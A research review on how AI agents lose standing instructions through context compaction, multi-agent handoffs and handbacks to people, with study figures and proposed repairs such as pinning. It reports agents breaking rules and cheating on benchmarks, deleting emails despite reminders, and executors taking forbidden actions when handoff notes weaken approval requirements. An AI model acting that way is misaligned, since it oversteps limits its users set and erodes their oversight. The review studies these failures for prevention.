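Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, though under a second model's stricter judging, the figure was about 75 percent. Summaries lost only 6 percent of feature requirements, such as what a button should do, but 36 percent of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 37 percent of exclusions, such as "don't touch this file".

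Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue. It needs a description of what to build, but it can continue without the instruction to leave a certain file alone. If the summary omits a feature requirement, the half-finished program may still show what the user wanted, but it won't show that the user asked the model to pause for review. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern among hospital interns, who passed on tasks more reliably than facts that were just good to know.

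### Ten compactions in a row

The first summary loses 0.92 of three rules, or about 31 percent. If every compaction independently removed 31 percent of the remaining rules, about 2.5 percent (0.69^10) would be left after ten, a loss of about 97 percent. Salle and colleagues report a loss of 1.93 of three rules, or 64 percent, at the tenth compaction.

One likely reason is that the losses aren't independent. The rules most at risk tend to be lost early. The model can easily copy a rule that survives the first summary into the next summary, because the rule is now in a short document, perhaps under a heading such as "Instructions".

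Averaging over different models has the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the runs use a model that loses 5 percent of its remaining rules at each compaction and the other half use one that loses 57 percent. The average loss at the first compaction is 31 percent, as observed. After ten, the first model still has 60 percent of its rules and the second has almost none, so the overall loss is 70 percent. Differences between models could explain most of the gap even if each model loses a fixed share of its remaining rules each time.

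The mix of runs also changes as compactions accumulate, which has the opposite effect. At the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues tried, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run and GPT-5.4 about 15, but Claude Opus 4.6 only about five. Summaries from the tenth compaction onward therefore come disproportionately from the models that drop the most rules. Some of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may reflect which runs last that long, so the figures don't necessarily show how a typical run changes. To measure that, researchers would have to follow each rule from one summary to the next within the same run.

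### Good scores and broken rules

An agent can lose its rules without doing any worse at its task. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 also barely changed. At the lowest threshold, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing published research, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

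Salle and colleagues call these tests compaction-friendly because the goal is fixed and the agent can save its work in files, which it can reread after a compaction. The score also depends on whether the program works, so it can stay high when an agent has forgotten how it was supposed to do the job.

Agents may break rules for reasons other than having lost them. Salle and colleagues write that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, which would mean that lost rules didn't start it, but their appendix supports this for only one model. On the two main programs, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 offending runs, compared with one of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In most of the GPT runs, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule.

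That timing is weak evidence, because the GPT models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so a violation at any later point would probably have followed the loss of a rule. A fairer test compares violations after summaries that omitted a rule with violations after summaries that kept it. The agents broke omitted rules in 0.6 percent of cases and retained ones in 0.3 percent, but with only 26 violations in all, chance could easily explain the difference. In the real coding sessions, among instructions that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped and 26 of the 137 that it had kept, a difference that chance could also explain.

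Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment is stronger evidence that a missing instruction changes behavior, because the researchers controlled whether the agent received the reminder. But it covers only one model and one task. Lost rules are not the main problem for Claude Opus 4.6 on ProgramBench, since it usually cheated while the rules were still in its context.

### Why another study found much heavier losses

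Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, CONPACT, in which the compaction methods kept an average of 17 percent of the standing instructions, compared with 81 percent in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions. The two studies differ in at least three ways.

The first difference, the kind of instruction tested, explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues tested only instructions about how to work, not the task itself. Salle and colleagues also included feature requirements, which nearly always survive. Without those requirements, their 81 percent would fall only to about 74.

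The models matter more, because Wang and colleagues mostly used open models that are smaller than the ones behind commercial coding agents. They also tested two methods that don't write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes words that carry little information, and both lost practically every instruction. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the test, kept 7 to 98 percent of the instructions, depending on the material.

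The set-up was also harsh. The researchers wrote 15 instructions and, in the main test, put one of them in the first message of a history about 100,000 tokens long. For the chat version, they made each history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. A model summarizing such a history might understandably treat a remark in the first conversation as no longer relevant, although the instruction did begin with "For the rest of this session". In a real coding session, an instruction usually concerns the work that follows it, and the agent may repeat it along the way.

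Patchwork histories aren't the whole explanation, because retention was also low in long research tasks that each came from a single run. When Wang and colleagues tested 126 instructions from real requests for software fixes, no method kept more than 28.6 percent. The studies have no models or material in common, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. It seems reasonable to treat 81 percent as a figure for one compaction by a good commercial agent, and 17 percent as a warning about weaker models with long, varied histories.

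In CONPACT, as in the other study, instructions about how to reach a result were lost most often, and this was true of every method CONPACT tested. Users can improve retention somewhat by calling an instruction important, saying that it applies to the whole session, repeating it or, in most cases, giving it late. With the tool-using agent's histories, the strongest wording raised the share of instructions that gpt-oss-120b retained from 9 to 24 percent under one summarization prompt and from 24 to 37 percent under another.

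### What no summary can keep

Some loss is unavoidable because the model has to write the summary before anyone knows the next question. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this as a game. One player reads the history and writes a message of limited length. Someone then picks a question without having seen the message, and a second player has to answer it from the message alone. Computer scientists already study this arrangement as one-way communication. The paper proves that, for any set of possible questions and any tolerated error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message in the matching communication problem, so known results about message length also apply to summaries.

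One of their examples is an agent that has recorded the outside software packages a program depends on. The user later provides a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the program uses any of them. If two different sets of dependencies led to the same summary, at least one package would be in only one of the sets. An agent with only the summary would have to give the same answer about that package in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them.

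To be right every time, the summary must therefore be different for every possible set. If there are N dependencies and a string of m bits identifies each package, this takes at least about:

N × (m − log₂ N) bits

For 1,000 dependencies and 64-bit identifiers, that comes to about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the full list, so little compression is possible. The limit applies to every model, however capable, because it concerns how much information the summary holds.

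Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's commercial compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses and told it it would have to recognize them later. After compaction, it answered 51 to 56 percent of the yes-or-no questions wrongly, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, which is a standard data structure, would have been wrong about a third of the time. The summaries contained descriptions of the kinds of address on the list and a note that the addresses themselves hadn't fit.

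The theorem explains why an agent can't keep every detail that might matter, but it doesn't excuse losing the rules on ProgramBench. The three prohibitions take up a few dozen words and fit in any summary, so dropping one such as "no internet access" is a poor choice about what to keep. The proof covers only a single compaction. Further compactions can't recover what was lost, but Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors grow.

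### When the instruction is still there

Agents also neglect instructions that are still in the window. Models tend to use their input less well as it gets longer, which developers call context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found accuracy drops of 13.9 to 85 percent with longer inputs, even when all the relevant information was present. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task. When Tirmazi and colleagues left all 15,000 addresses in the window (about 500,000 tokens), Claude Opus 4.8 got only 2 percent of the questions wrong.

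The two problems look alike to the user, since the agent fails to follow an instruction either way. A developer can tell them apart by checking the exact text that the software sent to the model just before the mistake. If the instruction is missing, the developer needs a way to put it back. If it's there, the developer can try repeating it near the end of the text or shortening the rest. A model may also read an instruction and disregard it, as may have happened in the 13 inbox sessions where the agent deleted emails despite a fresh reminder.

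The remedies can conflict. Compacting early keeps the input short, and Wang and colleagues found that summaries of shorter histories keep more instructions, up to about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens. But it also means more compactions over a long task, and each one can lose information.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to pin the instructions, which means storing them outside the summary and adding them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction onto a list. The lists held 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. Given a choice between two actions, a model with the list chose the one that complied with the instruction 93 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent without it. Asking the summarizer more pointedly to preserve instructions instead left retention in the chat histories below 40 percent.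 The software must also remove outdated instructions from the list. If a user says "don't delete anything yet" and later gives permission, the agent will otherwise receive both.

A simpler version keeps the user's original request word for word, as the system in *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) does. This would have preserved all three ProgramBench rules, but it doesn't protect instructions the user adds later.

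Notes in files can hold far more than a pinned list, but they help only if the agent opens them. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and gave its location in the summary. The agents scored no better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that has lost a rule has no more reason to look for it than Mrs. Lind's night doctor had to look for a plan about fluids. Files suit details that the agent will know it needs, such as the list of dependencies.

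Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, checks each summary before the agent uses it. The agent continues with its full history while the model writes the summary, and has usually taken two to four more steps by the time the summary is ready. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans those steps relied on, and has it corrected if not. Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points on web research and coding tasks with two fairly small models. Writing the summary in parallel without the judge brought no such gain, so the gain seems to come from the checking.

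About 90 percent of the compaction failures examined were omissions, which are hard to spot in a summary that reads well. But the check can catch an omission only if the missing information matters within the next few steps. If the agent is sorting emails and won't delete any for another hour, those steps may not show that it needs permission to delete them.

Jiang and colleagues apply a related idea in training, rewarding a model for summaries that let it behave as it would have with the full history. Compared with training on task success alone, this improved a small model's results by 4.6 points in web research and 4.3 in coding. They measured completed tasks, so their results don't show whether such training also preserves prohibitions.

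Selective removal deletes parts of the agent's history instead of summarizing them. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When space runs short, a fixed procedure deletes the oldest actions first, because their results are already saved in files, and then the oldest exploration that no remaining action depends on. It never deletes a user's message, so instructions keep their original wording. The scheme relies on the agent labeling its work correctly, and frequent deletions can raise computing costs. The only evidence so far is one session of 89 tasks run by the scheme's inventors, who found no measurable drop in accuracy compared with doing each task separately.

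Pinning has the best evidence for preserving standing instructions. They are short, so pinning them takes little space and there is no good reason to summarize them. The other methods are better suited to the much larger body of facts and findings that an agent collects as it works. A model may still fail to follow a perfectly preserved instruction, so for an action that can't be undone, it is safer to put the check outside the model. If the email program had required the user to click a button before anything was deleted, it wouldn't have mattered what the summary left out.

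## What is lost in handoffs between AI agents and back to people

Pinning keeps an instruction in front of the agent that received it. When several agents share a job, the instruction also has to reach agents that never saw the user's message, usually through a note from another agent.

Suppose a company wants to send a supplier a document about its security measures before a deadline, and gives the job to three agents. The reviewing agent reads the company's policies and finds that the security team has to approve the document first and hasn't done so. The planning agent reads the review and writes a plan that describes the approval as a formality that can be completed afterward. The executing agent, which has seen only the plan, notes that approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

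*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to distinguish between a fact still appearing in a handoff note and that fact still restricting what the next agent does. The plan mentioned that the approval was missing, but that fact no longer restricted anything. Someone who searched the plan for the word "approval" would find it and could wrongly conclude that the handoff had worked.

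### How a requirement turns into a remark

Sun and colleagues call an unresolved condition that rules out an action a blocker, and describe it with four fields:

1. Stop status: the agent may not take the action yet (don't send the document).
2. Prerequisite: what has to happen first (a security review).
3. Responsible authority: who can make it happen (the security team).
4. Fallback: what the agent may do in the meantime (request approval).

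They ran 1,296 episodes on invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. In every episode, a reviewing model with full information had correctly found the blocker. A separate call to a model then produced a handoff note, and the researchers varied how it did so. The executor saw the task, the note and a list of possible actions, but not the policies. The main results were:

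| What happened to the blocker in the note | Episodes | Blockers weakened or lost | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to settle | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Repeated compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| An earlier approval or exception cited instead | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
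| Compression that kept the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged nearly every blocker, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. This is possibly because 46 percent of the repeatedly compressed notes still contained the fallback, which gave the executor a safe option. In a related test, adding only the fallback to damaged notes cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81 to 11 percent. Judging a handoff by its outcome will therefore miss the damage when an agent acts safely on a bad note.

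The researchers also ran 64 notes, most of them damaged, through two versions of the executor, which took a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs. After the researchers restored all four fields, the executor took no forbidden actions and recognized the blocker in 99.2 percent of runs, up from 6.2 percent. Leaving out only the stop status led to forbidden actions in 7 percent of runs, while leaving out any other single field led to none. In a related test, adding the stop status alone prevented every forbidden action, but adding only the prerequisite left the rate at 73 percent, so those executors could read that approval was missing and still not treat it as a reason to stop.

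Telling the executor to check for authorization worked nearly as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6 percent of runs on the same damaged notes. But the reminder protects only the agent that receives it. If that agent passes the note on, the next reader gets the same weakened blocker.

The experiment's design accounts for part of these large effects. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so once a note had turned the blocker into a caveat, going ahead was close to following instructions. The perfect result for direct handoffs is unsurprising because the researchers supplied the correct record. They also imposed the other transformations, so the 76.7 percent doesn't estimate how often agents weaken blockers on their own. In the repeated compression condition, a single model response simulated all the stages.

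The choice of model also mattered a lot. Across all conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode took forbidden actions in 58 percent of episodes. GPT-5.4-mini took none, although 23 percent of its blockers were weakened or lost. The mechanism generalizes best, because any executor that has only the note and trusts it can't tell a caveat from a requirement that an earlier agent weakened.

### Which details a short note drops

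Agents also weaken restrictions when they are short of space, even if nobody steers them to. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which a conversation contained facts the next agent needed, along with remarks about their use, such as "for the coordinator only". They had models write handoff notes and scored each item from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

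With no tight limit on length, GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 for the remarks and 0.99 for the facts. With a limit of 25 words, its score for the remarks fell to 0.69, while its score for the facts stayed above 0.99. Two open models lost more. Across the three models, the shortest notes entirely omitted between 25 and 39 percent of the remarks but none of the facts. This resembles the compaction results, in which summaries kept feature requirements and dropped exclusions.

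The comparison wasn't quite even, because the scenarios contained about twice as many remarks as facts, and 25 words can't hold everything. Some kinds of remark also survived better than others. In GPT-5-mini's shortest notes, prohibitions such as "do not include in the final report" scored 0.87, expressions of doubt such as "probably" scored 0.48, and statements about where information came from, such as "Alex told me this privately", scored 0.29. A reader would still learn not to put something in the report, but might mistake a guess for a fact or not realize that something was said in private.

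The wording of a restriction affected whether the next agent obeyed it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave agents sensitive information and asked them to write something for an audience that shouldn't see it. GPT-5-mini revealed the information in 44 of 48 cases when the handoff note contained no restriction, in 35 when it included "use discretion", and in two when it stated plainly that the information was confidential. Vague wording is therefore risky even if every agent copies it perfectly.

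A handoff can also help. GPT-5-mini revealed the restricted information in 20 of 48 cases when it worked as a single agent and read the whole original conversation, including the explicit restriction. This was ten times as many cases as when it received a note that stated the restriction clearly.

### Failures across multi-agent systems

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The supplier's document could illustrate all three groups, since the system gave the executor no access to the policies, the planner changed the meaning of the review, and nothing checked the action against the rules.

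*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability, in which the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. A weak finding can gain authority this way just by being passed along, much as a mistake on a hospital's printed sheet does.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models won't be enough to remove these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organization. Sun and colleagues' results only partly support that argument. In their smaller check on other models, with 68 episodes each, GPT-5.4 without its thinking mode weakened or lost 3 percent of blockers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash weakened or lost 60 percent, so choosing a better model would clearly help. But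 GPT-5.4's figure rose to 18 percent with thinking switched on, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably prevent these failures.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication lapses between agents, but only in runs that ended with a wrong answer. Like the incident collections from medicine and aviation, it has no successful cases for comparison.

### Free text and fixed forms

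An omission is visible on a form, as an empty box, but not in a paragraph. If every handoff note had a box for each of Sun's four fields, software could reject any note with a blank stop status, and the executor wouldn't need to suspect an omission.

The evidence that forms preserve more is mixed. Wang, Goyal and colleagues compared three formats without a tight word limit, and scored how well the remarks about use survived:

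| Model | Free text | Fixed sections | Separate labeled fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Fixed sections helped one model considerably and made little difference to the other two. The most elaborate form did worse than free text for two of the three models, although GPT-5-mini's completed forms averaged more than eight times the length of the original conversation.

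A form can work very well if it is filled in correctly. In another test, researchers gave each fact a correct list of who was allowed to see it, and neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B revealed anything in 48 cases. When the researchers reversed the entries, GPT-5-mini revealed the information in 44 cases and DeepSeek in 38. Agents follow a labeled field closely, so a wrong entry can do as much harm as no entry. The test didn't cover the remaining problem of getting a model to fill in the list accurately.

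For handing over unfinished programming work, free-form notes and forms worked about equally well. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had another agent take over the half-edited files. When both agents ran on the Qwen model and the successor had only the files, it needed a median of 99 recorded actions and tool results to finish. Free-form notes reduced that to 53, and a form with fields for changed files, test results, uncertainty and the risk of undoing the work reduced it to 55. The successor solved 46 percent of the tasks without notes and 51 percent with either kind, a difference that chance could explain. The notes mainly saved the successor from rediscovering what the first agent already knew.

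KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the notes as historical evidence and check the files before relying on them, almost the opposite of Sun and colleagues' instructions. This advice only helps an agent that has something to check. A coding agent can rerun a test, but Sun's executor had no way to look up whether the security team had approved anything.

Some information is missing because nobody ever supplied it, and a form can prompt an agent to ask. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, describe a model that was asked to simulate a cube under compression. It immediately wrote a 193-line program, making up the cube's size, its material and how far to compress it. In their system, a first agent compares the request with a checklist and asks the engineer about whatever is missing. A planning agent then divides the work into steps, each with an objective, an approach and a way to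 verify the result, and an executing agent must verify each step before starting the next. The system passed 16 of 18 runs, but Lei and colleagues didn't test the same agents with free-form notes, so it is unknown how much the forms contributed.

### When the full history makes things worse

It might seem safest to pass on the complete record and avoid summaries altogether. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested this by switching models partway through 500 software-repair tasks. The new model always received the edited files. It also received the full history, a summary, or nothing else about the earlier work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with summaries written by the outgoing model:

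| Switch | Full history | Summary | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 |

A stronger model did better when it took over without the weaker model's history, but a weaker model did worse without the stronger one's. This is probably because the history contains the earlier model's mistakes as well as its discoveries, and a strong successor has more to lose from the mistakes. On the Claude tasks, it would have been better to discard Haiku's work and start again with Opus than to continue it. Letting Opus take over with the full history cost an average of $1.61 per task, while starting again cost $0.90, including the discarded work, and solved 79.2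 percent of the tasks.

Two effects are mixed together in such comparisons, because a summary both loses information and spares the model a long text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to separate them. Its formula for the handoff tax, h, amounts to:

h = (loss with the summary − loss with the full history) + the part of the full history's loss that is due to its extra length

"Loss" here is the negative logarithm of the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time with either the history or the summary, so the summary seems to do no harm. If the agent would have succeeded 90 percent of the time with the history's information in a shorter text, the history's extra length accounts for a loss of ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.12. The handoff tax is also about 0.12, but the benefit of a shorter text hid it. The tax can be negative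 if the history was misleading enough that a successor does better without it.

Ganz and colleagues scored only whether the repaired programs worked, so their results don't support discarding a user's restrictions along with the history. An outgoing agent can pass on the restrictions and the results it has verified while leaving out its theories about the problem. The next agent then has some of the fresh perspective that helps a night doctor notice a mistake on the drug chart.

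### Handing the work back to a person

When an agent finishes or gets stuck, a person has to take over. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes a second agent that watches the first for signs of trouble, such as making the same tool call three times, and transfers the task to a person. The person should receive the original request, the conversation log, any partial results, the state of the task when it stopped, and an explanation of what the agent was trying to do and why it couldn't continue.

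The list is sensible, but the experiment gives it almost no support. The success rate rose from 76 to 84 percent with the monitor, but there were only three handoffs in 517 runs, and one of them succeeded, so handoffs can't explain a gain of 44 successes. The reported time for all 517 runs was 0.06 seconds, too short for anyone to have read a summary.

A complete log is also a poor handoff for a busy person. In KC and Budathoki's tests, the first prompt with the log had a median length of 87,000 characters, which would take about an hour to read. The notes added about 3,000 characters to the files-only prompt, and they saved the Qwen successor most of the effort that the log saved. A person needs the short version first, with the log available for checking.

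The contents of that version should depend on why the agent stopped. If the agent is blocked, Sun's four fields make a good request for help. In the supplier case, the agent would report that it hasn't sent the document, that the security team must approve it, and that it can submit the request for approval now. A button labeled "Send document?" leaves out the information the person needs to decide. The person may also approve the request by mistake, assuming the agent has already checked that it's allowed to send the document.

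When an agent hands over work as finished, the person needs to know what it changed, how it tested the changes, how to undo them, and what it assumed without checking. Someone who takes over without this information can do damage even if the agent did the work well. At 61 of KC and Budathoki's 181 interruption points, the program already passed the official tests, so the successor's job was to leave it working.

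Lei and colleagues' agent consults the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision has serious consequences, or when a step has failed a set number of times. The engineer can then allow more attempts, end the run or discuss the problem. Consulting only in these cases limits how often the agent interrupts. In their tests, however, another AI agent played the engineer, so the engineer didn't have to put down other work or remember what the simulation was for.

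Studies with real users suggest caution about relying on approvals. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent planned the steps and then carried them out, and people could be involved in both stages. Their involvement could help, but they easily misplaced their trust when a plan looked plausible. A well-written final report could have the same effect, because readers notice fluent writing immediately but have to open the files to check whether the report is accurate.

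### How long it takes to rebuild a picture

Research on partly automated cars has measured how long people need when a machine returns control to them. Drivers can usually grab the wheel or brake within a few seconds of an alert, but they need longer to understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each scene, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the scenes got longer, up to seven to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates kept improving up to 20 seconds.

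In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a driving simulator and found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. Their steering and attention were more stable when the automation switched off at regular, predictable times than when the switch depended on how long they had looked away from the road.

These times don't transfer to someone who returns to an agent after three hours, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windshield, while the agent's user has to reconstruct decisions that left no visible mark. The useful finding is that people can respond before they understand. A person who clicks "approve" two seconds after a request appears has shown only that they noticed it. Recording that click as informed consent is the same mistake as taking a colleague's "got it" as proof of understanding.

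Unlike a moving car, an agent can usually wait. If it stops before an action that can't be undone, its user can take ten minutes to read the report and check the files. Waiting is harder when the deadline is close. It is also harder when other agents are still changing the same files, because the report starts to go out of date while the user is reading it.

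## How a person's and an AI agent's understanding diverge over a long task

A person and an AI agent can end up with different ideas of a job even when the software has kept every message, so that compaction isn't to blame. Suppose that Ines, whose training day has moved online, asks an agent at nine in the morning to "set up registration and invite all the trainees". The job takes three hours, and she goes off to teach. By noon they have diverged in four ways:

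1. Ines never mentioned that the video service admits only 40 people.
2. The agent found two lists of trainees and used the longer one, with 46 names, without asking which she meant.
3. At ten she decided to split the day into two half-days. She told Tom but not the agent.
4. At eleven a speaker withdrew. The agent had copied the program onto the registration page at half past nine.

The limit and the choice of list separated them from the start, while the half-days and the speaker came up during the run.

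### What an instruction leaves out

*ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask for missing information, makes instructions incomplete by omitting part of the task, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Ines's request lacks a constraint (the limit of 40) and contains a vague term ("all the trainees"). The agent could have noticed the vague term because it found two lists, but nothing in the request or the files pointed to the limit.

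People often supply such details late. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied freelance software jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. In conversations where clients added requirements after the initial request, an average of 69 percent of the additions came in the first quarter. The rest came later, but the timestamps don't show how much of the software the freelancer had built by then.

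### Filling the gap without asking

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) proposed studying how language models establish common ground by counting how often they ask for clarification, acknowledge what was said, and ask follow-up questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) applied a longer list of such behaviors to real conversations with OpenAI models and compared them with dialogues in which a person played the assistant.

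Models asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns, while users asked models to clarify in 6 percent of theirs. Human assistants also asked in only 2 percent of turns, so the models' low rate doesn't by itself show a problem. But people talking to models had to correct or rephrase something in about 23 percent of turns, compared with about 7 percent for people talking to human assistants. The tasks differed, and Shaikh and colleagues warn against comparing the datasets too directly.

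Models tended to give more information than the user requested instead of asking for clarification. They did this in 45 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. A long answer can cover several readings of a vague request, but the user then has to find the right one. Models also produced too many acknowledgments, such as "I can help you write a story", which imply that the model understood the request but don't show that it did.

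Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble. In one dataset, 12 percent of users' first messages were repairs of some kind, such as a retry of an earlier request. After one such message, the chance that the next would also be a repair was 30 percent. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, but it could also arise if some conversations are harder than others. If each message had a 48 percent chance of being a repair in one conversation out of seven, and a 6 percent chance in the others, the overall rates would be exactly 12 and 30 percent, even though no failure caused another.

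The RIFTS test contains 1,740 opening requests. Most came from conversations where the user went on to repair, clarify or add to the request, and the rest needed only an answer. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the test's criteria on 96 percent of the requests that needed only an answer, but asked a suitable question on 2 percent of the others. These models are now old, and the test can be strict. For example, it requires a question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", where many people would want an answer first.

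### When a request arrives in pieces

An agent that guesses early has to undo the guess when the missing detail arrives. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. Then the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

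The 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested scored an average of 39 percent lower when they received an instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. Their best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues trace this partly to models that propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier attempts. The models also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions that they could confuse with the user's requirements.

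The wording of the pieces could also have caused the drop. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message, models kept 95 percent of their original score, so rewording explains little of their result. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) ran a similar comparison on 750 questions that require combining several facts, but found that for some systems, much of the loss came from the rewording.

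Newer models seem to handle missing details better, at least in some tests. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, had a simulated user reveal details in stages, revise them, or finish a related task and switch to the one that counted. Each kind of change happened twice. The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 got right:

| How the request developed | Math | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
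|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete from the start | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed in stages | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switch from a related task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The drop from 86 to 80 percent in software amounts to only three tasks out of 50. The losses in math are more reliable because there were 200 problems. Most of the math losses came from switching tasks.

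*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy fell from 92 percent when the whole task came in one message to 55 percent when it came in stages. Part of that drop seems to come from the test itself. On database questions, five quite different models fell from between 92 and 99 percent to 42 or 43 percent, so some feature of the dialogues or the scoring probably prevents any model from doing better. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 97 to 88 percent.

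Two other tests found that models did worse on follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75 to 59 after the first turn. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 went from 75 percent on the opening request to 69 percent on the second follow-up. The judge in *ToolTurns* couldn't see evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests, which may have made some good answers look unsupported. Later questions may also be harder than opening ones. Current models still seem to lose accuracy over several turns, but the results of these tests differ too much to give a single figure for the loss.

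### When the person or the world changes

Ines could have told the agent about the half-days, but telling the agent isn't always enough. Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user propose a change and then either accept or reject it. In one problem, someone is buying four bags of something for $300, considers buying two, and decides to stay with four, so the answer should still be $300.

A rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about half as much when the user only asked two clarifying questions about the same detail, so the extra conversation caused part of the loss. Many of the new errors contained the rejected value. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it were still in effect.

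Individual models differed widely around this average. Calculated from the published scores, the drop caused by a rejected proposal was about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and almost 19 for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

Restating the current request helps. Tack and colleagues found that repeating the user's full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after a task switch from 65 to 75 percent. This was still below the 80 percent it scored with a complete request, so material from the earlier task seems to interfere even when the new task is stated correctly. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, a recap at the end recovered about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost. A person who has changed direction several times may do better to start a new conversation with one complete request.

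In all these experiments the user reports every change. Ines didn't, and the agent had no file or web page where it could look up her decision about the half-days. She had little reason to mention it because she didn't know the agent was about to write "9 to 5" in 46 invitations.

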